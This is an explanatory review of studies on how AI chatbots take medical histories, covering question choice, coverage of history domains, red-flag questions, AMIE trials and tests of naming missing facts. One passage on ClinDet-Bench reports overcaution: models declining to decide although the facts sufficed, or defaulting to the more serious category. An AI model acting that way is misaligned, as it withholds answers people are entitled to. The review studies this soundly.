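The question about light scores much higher because it separates the two most likely diagnoses. A yes to sudden onset raises the chance of haemorrhage from 1% to 8%, which makes the diagnosis less certain but the need for a scan much clearer. The formula also treats yes and no as equally likely. Weighting them by their actual probabilities would make the gain for sudden onset slightly positive (0.02), but still far below the gain for light (0.34). Entropy measures uncertainty about which disease the patient has, without accounting for how much harm a mistake would do, so it can rank questions differently from the value-of-information method. The other parts of MedClarify's score might change the order, and with ten questions available the system could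 well ask about onset later.

### More questions or better ones

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases, using Llama 3.3 (70B) as the underlying model. They hid everything except the patient's demographic details and main symptom, and gave no answer options. Averaged over three sets of cases, the model got 16.6% right when it answered immediately, 43.5% with MedClarify, and 45.7% when it was given the full case.

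Most of that 27-point gain came from asking questions at all. A plain version, which asked whatever question the model generated next, reached 37.8%. MedClarify scored 5.7 points higher with slightly fewer questions (9.0 per case against 9.8). The choice of question doesn't account for all 5.7 points, because MedClarify also updates its probabilities differently.

The plain version nearly always used its ten questions, whereas the models in MediQ seldom asked any. In Wong and colleagues' set-up, the program kept the interview going until the confidence scores met its conditions, so the model couldn't end it just by answering. This is probably the simplest remedy for early stopping, though it can prolong the interview after the model has found the answer.

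One published example shows how choosing better questions can improve a diagnosis without adding more of them. A 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest, caused by acute pancreatitis. The plain version asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and chest wall, asked twice about differences in his pulse, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify also asked ten questions, including whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

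In a second experiment, Wong and colleagues cut the limit to five questions, so we can compare the effect of which questions a model asks with the effect of how many it asks. The table shows accuracy averaged over the same three sets of cases.

| Share of diagnoses correct | Plain, up to 5 | MedClarify, up to 5 | Plain, up to 10 | MedClarify, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 31.4% | 33.4% | 37.8% | 43.5% |
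| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.9% | 31.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.1% | 34.2% | 41.7% | 43.5% |

For GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the test, doubling the limit added 5.6 points to the plain version. MedClarify's method added only 1.8 points at the higher limit and did worse than the plain version at the lower one. For the other two models, doubling the limit helped slightly more than MedClarify did. Wong and colleagues describe their findings as consistent under the lower limit, but MedClarify did worse than the plain version in four of the nine comparisons there.

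The number of questions therefore matters up to about ten, which fits Mohamed and colleagues' finding that accuracy levels off after 6 to 12 turns. Beyond that point, more of the same questions won't help. The physicians' results suggest that much better interviews are possible within seven or eight turns. MedClarify's modest gain with GPT-5.1 shows that its way of choosing questions adds little to what a stronger model already does, not that the choice of questions is unimportant.

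The gains may also be smaller for someone typing at home. The simulated patient could report laboratory and imaging results, and in another example MedClarify asked for the result of a specialised blood test. When Wong and colleagues hid one kind of information at a time, hiding laboratory results lowered accuracy by 19.8 points and hiding imaging lowered it by 16.6, compared with 7.2 for symptoms and 1.1 for past medical history. So some of the accuracy recovered by asking questions probably came from test results that a patient with a new symptom wouldn't have.

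### Correct answers without an interview

All of these comparisons rely on the final diagnosis, which a model can get right without a proper history, so they barely distinguish a model that interviews the patient from one that guesses at once. Huang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model reportedly gets 60–70% of MediQ cases right from the opening facts alone. Li and colleagues' own results make that figure plausible, since Llama 3 got 58.5% right from the opening facts, only 2.4 points below its best result with questions.

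Much of the guessing uses no information about the patient. Llama 3 got 46.3% right from just the exam question and its answer options, compared with about 25% for picking at random. Adding the opening facts raised its score by 12 points. Such guesses are much harder without the options. On 129 diagnostic cases from MediQ, Wong and colleagues' model got 26.0% right from the opening facts when it had to name the disease without options. Mohamed and colleagues found that removing the options lowered their models' accuracy by 10 to 26 points, even when the models had the full case.

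Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting how much a model improves on its own answer from the opening facts, as a share of the improvement it would get from having all the facts. On that measure, Llama 3's 60.9% in MediQ becomes 9%. This still doesn't show whether the model asked sensible questions of a patient it would have diagnosed correctly anyway. A model that asked only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history would still be right about any patient whose headache was tension-type. Chouayfati and colleagues therefore link each question to the diseases whose symptoms it asks about, so an evaluator can see that none of those four questions tested for arteritis, whatever the patient had.

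## Skipped symptom reviews and missed warning signs

In one abdominal-pain case, OpenAI's o1-preview asked about vomiting and fever but did not properly explore how bad the pain was, whether it spread, or what set it off or eased it. These details help to tell appendicitis from an inflamed gallbladder. The model also did not ask about urinary or respiratory symptoms, and it asked too little about medicines, past illnesses and family history.

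The case comes from GPBench, a Chinese-language test of the skills a general practitioner needs. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models questioned a simulated patient, and three general practitioners marked the interviews against criteria that experts had written for each case. o1-preview scored highest for history-taking, with 55.2, and DeepSeek-R1 got no score because it largely failed to follow the instructions. The models generally beat general practitioners who took the same tests on multiple-choice questions, but even doctors with less than five years' experience took better histories than o1-preview.

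The 55.2 is a score for competence, not the percentage of necessary questions that o1-preview asked. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Newer tests use different cases and marking, so they can't show how much models have improved on this test, but they do suggest that the omissions persist. In MedRoundsQA, newer models still missed most of the recorded facts, though some of those facts were examination findings.

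The evidence from GPT-5 is weaker. Ismail, Azman and colleagues (2026), in *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, used it to write both sides of consultations for teaching medical students. Specialists rated the doctor's questions 4.52 out of 5 on average, but repeatedly commented that the probing was incomplete. GPT-5 knew each patient's diagnosis when it wrote the questions, so the study didn't test how well it interviews patients.

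### Coverage by part of the history

*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* gives a breakdown by domain. Researchers at Kyoto University tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with two prompts. The minimal prompt told it to interview the patient, ask one question per reply and end the conversation when appropriate. The detailed prompt set out an order for the interview:

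1. the reason for the visit and the features of the main symptom
2. other symptoms across the organ systems, with questions to support or rule out possible diagnoses, and risk factors
3. past illnesses and treatment
4. family history
5. smoking and alcohol

The researchers ran the model on each prompt with its "thinking" mode on and off. For comparison, they included Ubie, a commercial symptom checker that asks fixed multiple-choice questions.

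Six people without medical training played 66 patients, two for each of 33 common symptoms. Most of the cases came from textbooks. Two physicians made a checklist of the facts in each case, and three physicians then judged which of these facts the chatbot's questions had brought out. Past history in the table includes current treatments.

| Share of checklist items covered | Minimal prompt | Minimal prompt, thinking | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt, thinking | Ubie |
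|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the main symptom | 60.4% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 79.0% | 62.6% |
| Other symptoms | 75.8% | 78.7% | 76.0% | 80.1% | 64.7% |
| Past history | 45.6% | 53.5% | 36.0% | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| Family history | 21.4% | 58.9% | 7.1% | 98.2% | 3.6% |
| Social history | 21.1% | 19.3% | 12.0% | 45.3% | 11.4% |
| All items | 54.0% | 60.5% | 59.8% | 72.3% | 51.1% |

With the minimal prompt, the model mostly asked about symptoms and neglected the patient's background. Adding either thinking or the detailed prompt raised overall coverage by about 6 points, and adding both raised it by 18.

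With thinking turned off, the detailed prompt made the models' background histories worse. Coverage of family history fell from 21.4% to 7.1% (the equivalent of two cases out of 28), even though the prompt explicitly asked for it. The likely reason is that the prompt put past, family and social history last, and the software ended every conversation after 15 turns without warning the model. A model that spent too long on the symptoms would have run out of turns. The researchers noticed that the non-thinking versions tended to stay in the part of the history that the prompt emphasised early on, but they didn't analyse where conversations stopped.

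The structured prompt therefore closed the gaps in past and family history, but only when the model also reasoned before each question. It closed less than half of the gap in social history. Some of that shortfall comes from a mismatch between the prompt, which covered only smoking and alcohol, and the checklists, which also included work and other aspects of the patient's life.

The prompt hardly affected coverage of other symptoms. But the checklists included only the symptoms that a case mentioned as present or absent, so a model could get full marks without doing a proper review of systems. For a patient with abdominal pain, asking about vomiting and fever was enough if the textbook case mentioned no other symptoms.

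Coverage was lowest for complaints that can arise in many organ systems. Averaged across all five chatbots, it was 46% for nausea and vomiting and 48% for fever, compared with 78% for palpitations. In the two headache cases, the model with the detailed prompt and thinking covered 30 percentage points more of the checklist than the average for its other three versions. One of those patients had a subarachnoid haemorrhage with a sudden onset, like the one the chatbot in the invented exchange failed to ask about. But there were only two headache cases, and because the result covers the whole checklist, it doesn't show which versions asked how the pain began.

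The study tested one model and one detailed prompt, and it didn't measure whether better coverage led to better diagnoses.

### Questions about red flags

Coverage percentages give equal weight to a question about smoking and a question about sudden onset. Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues (2025) counted only the questions that could reveal a serious illness in *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*. Between August and December 2022, they tested four symptom checkers, which are programs that ask follow-up questions after the user enters symptoms. None was a chat model, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude asks about red flags.

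Two experienced general practitioners sorted 51 vignettes into 14 that needed emergency care the same day and 37 that did not. For the 37, they listed 77 red flags that a doctor should ask about. Two laypeople then entered every vignette into each program. Four other general practitioners, who did not know the purpose of the study, read the same vignettes and wrote down what else they would ask.

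The programs asked about 36.9% of the red flags on average and the physicians about 71.8%.

| | Average questions per case | Red flags covered |
|---|---|---|
| Symptomate | 17.4 | 17.5% |
| Ada | 17.6 | 26.6% |
| Babylon | 21.5 | 42.9% |
| Healthily | 39.2 | 60.4% |

The programs that asked more questions covered more red flags, but most of their questions were about something else. Combining the two columns gives roughly one red-flag question in every 24 to 48, though this is only an estimate because Sutaria and colleagues counted questions for just some of the cases. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes Healthily, the program that did best.

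The number of red flags the symptom checkers asked about also depended on who entered the symptoms. Ada asked about 14 of the 77 red flags when one layperson entered the cases and 27 when the other did, while Symptomate asked about 9 and 18. The chatbots in MedRoundsQA were similarly sensitive to the patient's wording, so coverage with one simulated patient may not predict coverage with another.

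The gap between programs and physicians was much smaller on the emergency cases. The programs sent 76.9% of them to emergency care and the physicians 85.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the emergency vignettes already contained enough information to justify urgent care, so a program that failed to ask about danger signs could still triage them correctly.

### What the physicians missed

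The physicians asked about 71.8% of the red flags, so a standard of perfect coverage is hard to defend. The best of the four asked about 77.9%, and the weakest asked about 58.4%, slightly fewer than Healthily did. All four would fail if missing even one listed red flag counted as unsafe.

In some ways, the comparison was also easier for them than a consultation would be. They could read the whole case before choosing their questions, and nobody had to sit through the interview. The programs had only the symptoms a layperson had chosen to enter.

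Some of the missing 28% may reflect disagreement about what counts as a red flag, rather than poor questioning. Red flags have no universal definition, and the two physicians who wrote the list relied partly on their own experience. A fairer test would give a model and several physicians the same patient and compare which red flags they asked about. It could separately report the red flags that nearly all the physicians asked about, because missing one of those is more clearly a mistake.

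Asking a question is also useful only if the program acts on the answer. Sutaria and colleagues couldn't test whether answering yes to a red-flag question changed the advice. When a program suggested the right condition, it typically also listed warning signs for the user to watch for.

### AMIE with patient-actors

Google's AMIE is the strongest evidence that language models can take a good history. Tu and colleagues compared it with primary care physicians in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Specialists rated the consultations on 32 measures, including history-taking, and gave AMIE significantly better ratings on 30. The ratings did not differ significantly on the other two, which covered recommending more urgent care when appropriate and not making things up. The actors playing the patients preferred AMIE on 25 of 26 measures.

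These ratings are evidence against the idea that language models inevitably take thin histories. Still, AMIE's better-rated interviews don't seem to have produced more useful information. AMIE diagnosed about as well from the physicians' conversations as from its own, and the actors typed a similar number of words to AMIE and to the physicians. Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose from conversations cut short at different points, and found that both AMIE and the physicians had collected enough information for an accurate differential within the first ten turns.

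The specialists may have rewarded thoroughness or a pleasant manner that made little difference to the diagnosis. The consultations also took place by text chat, so the study can't show that AMIE would match a doctor who can see, hear and examine the patient.

### AMIE with real patients

AMIE has since interviewed patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) invited adults with urgent care appointments to chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Between April and November 2025, 114 patients started a chat, 100 finished, and 98 of those attended their appointment.

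The clinic version had no special medical training. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its prompts took it through five phases, from the patient's complaint to a closing discussion. It kept a running record of the possible diagnoses and the information it still needed. Before giving an assessment, it summarised the history and asked the patient to correct any errors. Like the best version in the Kyoto test, it combined a general model with a structured interview and reasoning before each reply.

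Three physicians rated each conversation, and Brodeur and colleagues used the median rating. The raters found the past history inadequate in two of the 98 cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. In another 43 cases, AMIE skipped the family history and the raters judged this acceptable, though a checklist that required a family history from every patient would have counted these cases as failures.

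The raters were co-authors of the study, and they had no physicians' interviews to compare with AMIE's. Every patient used AMIE, so the study doesn't show whether the same patients would have given a fuller history to a nurse, a paper form or their own doctor. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed or asked to end it. No one stopped any of the 100 completed chats, but the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as about 3%. The patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

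The March 2026 preprint reports three occasions when supervising physicians stepped in without stopping the chat, two of which dealt with warning signs. One physician asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, with higher figures. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five cases in which the physicians gave clinical clarification. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* says supervisors added missing clinical information in those five cases. If that is right, a physician filled a gap in about one chat in twenty.

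The study was also a weak test of red-flag questions, because its patients probably had few red flags. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied whether AMIE can safely direct a real patient to emergency care. The woman with the headache could have joined the study only if someone had already asked her enough questions to rule out an emergency.

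### How much of the history to demand

These results don't settle whether a chatbot should ask about every organ system. None of the studies measured how often a question about a seemingly unrelated system changed a diagnosis, so the evidence for doing so is indirect.

The first argument against a full review is its length. At one question per reply, asking two questions about each of ten organ systems would take 20 turns. That alone is longer than the entire interview in the Kyoto test, and patients would answer no to most of the questions. The AMIE results also suggest that a history can support an accurate diagnosis without being complete, at least in scenarios written to have a correct diagnosis.

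A broad search can harm patients too. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, one clinician in the Boston study rated a chat somewhat harmful because AMIE's mention of lymphoma as a possibility might have made the patient anxious. The clinician's concern was about the list of diagnoses, but a long series of questions about cancer symptoms could have the same effect.

The case for a full review is that a physician reading the transcript can't know how the patient would have answered a question that wasn't asked. If one of those 43 patients had two relatives with brain haemorrhages, neither AMIE nor the physicians who approved leaving out the family history would have found out from the chat. A doctor who reads the summary later may also assume that the patient doesn't have a symptom it leaves out. Questions that seem unnecessary in most cases are most useful when the first guess about the cause is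 wrong.

A reasonable standard would require the questions closest to the complaint and be more flexible about the rest. A kidney stone or infection can cause abdominal pain, so o1-preview's failure to ask about urinary symptoms was a real fault. Not asking the same patient about hearing loss would usually be acceptable. The woman with the headache could have glaucoma, so a question about her eyes is close to the complaint even though the eyes belong to a different organ system.

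Background questions that are the same for nearly everyone don't need a language model. Ubie's fixed questions covered 94.7% of the past history in the Kyoto cases, more than any version of Qwen. They covered only 3.6% of the family history, so a form is thorough only on the topics its designers include. A service could collect past illnesses, medicines and family history on a form and keep the chatbot's limited turns for questions that depend on the complaint.

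The right length also depends on who sees the patient next. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted intake, describes a randomised trial in China that analysed data from 2,069 patients. Some spent about 3.5 minutes with a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, who received its report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA, and they found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Most of the physicians who found PreA useful named history collection among its most valuable features. The trial can't show how much the history itself helped, because the reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, while doctors in the control group received only the patient's age and sex.

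In that trial and in Boston, a clinician could still ask whatever the chatbot had left out. The Boston clinicians told Brodeur and colleagues that AMIE had shifted their appointments from collecting information to checking it. A person typing at home may have no appointment, so a warning sign the chatbot misses is more likely to go unnoticed. An interview that is thorough enough before a clinic visit may be too short when the chatbot's advice determines whether the person goes to the clinic.

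## Whether models can name the missing fact

A chatbot that doesn't ask how a headache began may not know that it needs this fact, or it may be able to name the missing fact and answer anyway. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so researchers have given models problems with a known gap and asked them directly what is missing. If training to give complete replies were the only reason models commit to an answer too early, they should do well on these tests.

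Most of the problems are puzzles, sums or clinical scores, because researchers can prove which fact is missing from them, which they can rarely do with a patient's message.

### Problems with one missing fact

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, built problems that a model can solve after asking a single question. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model is asked how many she has now:

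eggs now = eggs at the start − eggs eaten

The problem gives the number eaten but not the number at the start. The model doesn't have to solve it. It only has to choose from a list:

- No question is needed.
- How many eggs did Janet have at the start?
- How many eggs did she eat?

The first choice is wrong because Janet could have started with any number of eggs, and the third would only supply a fact the problem already states. Only the second would supply a missing fact that is enough to solve the problem. The problem is incomplete but not ambiguous, since everyone can agree on what it means. The woman's headache message is similar, because her question is clear but the facts needed to answer it are missing.

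The full test covers school maths problems written in words, the same kind of problems written as equations, logic puzzles and planning puzzles. Each logic puzzle gives rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model has to work out whether she has some other trait. In the planning puzzles, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start. Li and colleagues ran the test between June 2024 and March 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced. The table shows results for four of them, with no worked examples in the prompt.

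| Chose a correct question | Maths in words | Maths as equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 98.0% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 96.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 94.7% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 96.7% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

The maths problems were much easier partly because they offered fewer choices, about 3.5 on average compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. They also needed shorter chains of reasoning. A simple search program limited to three steps found a correct question for 87% of the equations, but for only 39% of the logic puzzles and 6% of the planning puzzles.

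To check whether the harder puzzles were simply beyond the models, Li and colleagues put the missing fact back and asked the models to solve the completed problems. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles, yet it had chosen a correct question for only 27.4% of them. Lucky guesses could have inflated the first result, because the answer to a logic puzzle is true or false and some puzzles had several completed versions. They are much less likely in planning, where the model has to produce a whole plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still chose the wrong question for 46% of the planning puzzles it could solve when complete.

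Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models reply "not sure". Models that were better at spotting incomplete problems were only slightly better at choosing the right question. The correlation was about 0.1 for logic and planning, and just under 0.3 for maths. In planning, GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% of the problems, though 41.8% of them lacked a necessary fact.

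### Problems with several missing facts

Patients usually leave out more than one fact. Huang and colleagues therefore extended this approach in August 2026 to problems that lack up to four. The man whose HEART risk factors and troponin were both missing would be a two-fact problem. Their test, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in maths, logic, gene regulation, clinical decision-making and a guessing game. They tested models in three ways:

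1. The model says how many facts are missing.
2. It names the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer.
3. It asks for one fact at a time, hears each answer, and decides when to stop and give its own.

For the third test, they introduced a measure called final sufficiency, which records whether the facts the model collected leave only one possible answer. A model that collects those facts but reasons its way to a wrong answer still gets credit for final sufficiency, while a lucky guess counts only towards accuracy.

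In the first test, on logic puzzles, the models almost never said that nothing was missing (0.6% of problems). But the set seems to contain only incomplete problems, so this doesn't show that the models can tell complete problems from incomplete ones. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, although the options included two lower numbers and two higher ones.

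In the second test, no model named exactly the right set more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or 20% with three. The instructions may have lowered these scores. They allowed up to four choices and asked for the most informative combination, not the smallest, so a model that named both missing facts and two others got no credit. Telling the models how many facts were missing, and requiring exactly that many choices, removed this problem but improved their scores only modestly. A chatbot might gain little from being told how many questions to ask if it can't work out which ones matter.

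Some models did far better in the live interaction. The next table shows results for logic puzzles with three facts missing.

| | Average turns | Collected enough facts | Answered correctly | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 85.8% | 93.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 40.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 38.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |

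GPT-5 nearly always collected enough facts, partly by asking more questions than it needed to. The two Gemini models usually stopped too soon, even though the prompt, unlike a patient's message, warned them that the initial facts were insufficient and told them not to guess.

Most of this failure doesn't show in the Gemini models' accuracy. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had been right in the 38% of cases where it had enough facts and had guessed between true and false in the other 62%, it would have scored 38% plus half of 62%, or 69%, almost exactly its actual score.

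Asking a poor question early mattered less than stopping too soon. When a model's first question was irrelevant but its second was useful, it collected enough facts nearly as often as when its first question was useful. The difference was within 5 percentage points for 12 of the 14 models compared. When three facts were missing, models that took more turns tended to collect enough facts more often (a correlation of 0.66), while the quality of their first three questions made almost no difference.

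However, stopping early isn't a fixed trait of a model. In one set of gene-regulation problems with four facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough facts 90.6% of the time and GPT-5 only 62.8%.

### Clinical pathways and the order of questions

For the clinical problems, Huang and colleagues turned 59 diagnostic algorithms, based on textbooks and guidelines, into decision trees. Each tree starts with a complaint and branches according to the findings. In the tree for pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. The researchers hid the last one to four findings on a path and gave the model the rest, along with lists of permitted questions and possible recommendations. They also added irrelevant questions from other trees to the list of questions.

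| With 10 irrelevant items added | Correct, one finding hidden | Correct, four hidden | Share of the four hidden findings requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 77.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 65.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.6% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 31.7% | 53.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash did best here, though it had collected enough facts in fewer than half of the harder logic puzzles. Medical knowledge may have helped it identify what was missing. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the models had collected enough facts by the end of the clinical problems, so some of the correct recommendations may have been guesses from the list. Another language model answered the questions, and the researchers checked 200 of its replies and found that 7% were clear mismatches.

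Models were more accurate when they requested the hidden findings in the tree's order, even when they eventually requested all of them. The share of hidden findings a model requested was the best predictor of accuracy, and order was generally second. Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy.

It is hard to establish from the data that the order of questions affects accuracy, because the models chose the order themselves. The same findings lead to the same recommendation in any order. A model that knows the pathway will probably ask in the right order and interpret the answers correctly, so the order may just reflect what it knows. But order still predicted accuracy when the researchers gave the models the algorithms word for word, which should have reduced differences in knowledge. Perhaps an answer is harder to use when it arrives before the finding needed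 to interpret it.

In a clinic, order also matters because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, real questions and tests differ in effort, delay and risk. One finding in the pelvic-pain tree comes from a laparoscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the abdomen with a camera. The evaluation counts this as one question, the same as asking how long the pain has lasted.

### Filling the gap with a likely value

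*ClinDet-Bench* helps explain how a model can reach a conclusion without a necessary fact. In February 2026, Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, cases based on 16 clinical scores. They tested each model only on scores whose rules it had explained correctly. The model had to say whether the patient met the score's threshold, didn't meet it, or couldn't be classified from the information given.

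With a prompt that asked only for this judgement, the models were right in 93–100% of complete cases. When facts were missing but none could change the decision, they were right in 80–100%. When a missing fact could change the decision, they were right in only 11–64%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score, 11%, which rose to 57% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the failure depends heavily on the prompt.

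A physician then examined the 125 wrong answers that the eight models gave with the step-by-step prompt. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item and based its conclusion on that value.

The CHADS2 stroke-risk score illustrates this error. Suppose a man with atrial fibrillation has high blood pressure. His notes show that he is under 75 and doesn't have heart failure or diabetes, but not whether he has had a stroke. He scores 3 points if he has had one and 1 point if he hasn't, and a score of 2 or more means high risk. A model that assumes he hasn't had a stroke, perhaps because most people haven't, will classify him as not high risk, even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

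Assuming a value does no harm when the decision is determined without it, so the errors it causes should all be in undetermined cases. The accuracy figures imply that the models made 102 errors in those cases, and the physician attributed the same number to assumed values. If these are the same errors, practically every premature judgement came from an assumed value, at least in the reasoning the models wrote down.

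In most of the other errors (18 of the 125), the models were too cautious. They either declined to decide because information was missing, even though the remaining facts were enough, or chose the more serious category to be safe.

Watanabe and colleagues argue that reducing premature judgements inevitably leads to more unnecessary refusals to decide. Gemini 3 Pro's results are enough to show that this trade-off isn't inevitable, even though there were only about 30 undetermined and 30 determined cases. A more cautious prompt raised its accuracy on undetermined cases from 43% to 67%, and it still got every determined case right. Llama 4 Maverick did show the trade-off, as the same change of prompt raised its accuracy on undetermined cases from 64% to 86% but lowered it on determined cases from 81% to 62%.

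Asking the models to check their own answers didn't help, even when the researchers counted only the answers a model had approved.

### Unknown and absent

When a model fills in a missing fact, it often assumes the answer is "no". This treats a symptom nobody asked about, which is unknown, like one the patient was asked about and doesn't have. If a doctor's note doesn't mention a symptom, that is some evidence that the symptom is absent, since doctors don't always write down negative answers. The same omission in a patient's message is much weaker evidence, because the patient may not know that the symptom matters.

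Vera Zúñiga found that treating missing findings as normal put 8.5% of the synthetic patients in too low a risk category. In 40.0% of cases, it also led to choosing a category before the facts had determined one, though most of these choices were correct because normal findings are common. On the published case reports, the same assumption gave the right category for only 69% of patients, and for 22% of those scored with HEART.

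The alternative that Vera Zúñiga proposed in September 2026 leaves the decision about when to stop to ordinary code:

1. A language model reads the note and marks each input to the score as present, absent or unknown, quoting the words that support its choice.
2. Code checks that the quotation really appears in the note. If it doesn't, the code changes the input to unknown.
3. Code works out which risk categories are still possible, and stops if there is only one.
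4. Otherwise, it asks the clinician about an unknown input that could change the category, then returns to step 3.

Keeping "unknown" as a separate category also makes some of the model's mistakes less dangerous. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, missed 17% of the findings that the notes recorded as absent, but it marked them as unknown. Because the code could then follow up on any that mattered, these mistakes usually led to an extra question rather than a wrong category. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the more dangerous mistake of marking an unmentioned finding as absent, but only in about one in 45 cases.

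For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 handled the whole task itself. It received the note and a list of the score's inputs, and at each turn it could question the simulated clinician, run the calculator, answer, or declare the case impossible to determine. The clinician was either ideal or unreliable. The unreliable one couldn't answer 10% of questions, got 5% wrong, and gave a range instead of an exact value for a quarter of the numerical answers.

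| | Code decides when to stop | Claude Opus 5.5 decides | Missing treated as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ideal clinician | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Answered too early, ideal clinician | 0.0% | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Correct, unreliable clinician | 87.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early, unreliable clinician | 0.0% | 2.7% | 38.7% |
| Under-triaged, unreliable clinician | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8.4% |

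Claude Opus 5.5 answered too early in two or three of the 1,200 cases with the ideal clinician and in about 32 with the unreliable one. The note already settled the category in half of the cases, so the model could answer too early only in the other half, where the rates were about 0.4% and 5%. Still, it rarely assumed a missing fact and answered anyway, even when the clinician couldn't help. With the ideal clinician, 9.5% of its questions were unnecessary because the answers couldn't have changed the category.

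Treating missing findings as normal gave the highest accuracy with the unreliable clinician, but only because this method seldom asked questions and the scoring counted every refusal to answer as an error. The method still under-triaged about one patient in twelve, and a test that reports only accuracy would rank it first even though it was the most dangerous.

These results come from a single author, the emergency physician Vera Zúñiga, who used synthetic notes and a simulated clinician. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, which Vera Zúñiga acknowledges were cleaner and more complete than real ones. They may also have been easier for other Claude models to read. The code can only generate questions about inputs to a score that someone has already chosen, so determining the HEART category of a patient with chest pain won't reveal a torn aorta.

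### Working from a list and working without one

Claude Opus 5.5 almost never answered too early, while the models in ClinDet-Bench did so in a third or more of the undetermined cases, even though both studies used clinical scores. Opus 5.5 is newer, and it also had an easier task. It had a list of inputs, a calculator and someone to ask, while the models in ClinDet-Bench had to remember the inputs and couldn't ask anyone. Neither study tested the same model under both conditions, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

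The tests also vary in how much of the problem they solve for the model in advance.

| | What the model receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| QuestBench | A list containing the right question | Which question it is |
| MT-InfoSeek, clinical problems | Permitted questions and possible recommendations | Which questions to ask, in what order, and when to stop |
| ClinDet-Bench | The name of a score | The score's inputs, and whether the missing ones matter |
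| Vera Zúñiga's experiment | The score's inputs and a calculator | Which inputs to ask about, and when to stop |
| A patient's message | The message | Which diseases are possible, which facts would separate them, which to ask about, and when to stop |

A list of relevant facts makes it much easier for a model to name the missing one. If the chatbot in the headache example had a form with a box for "speed of onset", it would only have to find the empty box. Without the form, it first has to generate haemorrhage as a possible cause, and then identify speed of onset as a fact that helps to distinguish one from a benign headache.

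The guessing game in MT-InfoSeek is closer to an open interview, because the model has to make up its own questions. Given 20 turns to identify a common animal, place, food or object, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 47.8% of the time and GPT-5-mini 42.3%. Early questions ruled out most possibilities, but later ones often failed to distinguish between the similar candidates that remained. A doctor faces a similar difficulty when two diseases share most of their symptoms.

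When Huang and colleagues added 10 irrelevant items to the clinical lists, GPT-5's accuracy with one finding hidden fell from 79.3% to 74.5%. Adding 10 more lowered it only to 73.9%. Removing the lists might lower accuracy more, because even a long list includes the right question, which a model in an open interview may never think of.

This may also be why persistence helped in the logic puzzles but not in MedRoundsQA, where models that held longer interviews were no more accurate. A model that keeps choosing from a fixed list of Alice's traits will eventually reach the ones that matter, but in an open interview it can keep asking about stress, screen time and hydration without ever reaching the relevant facts.

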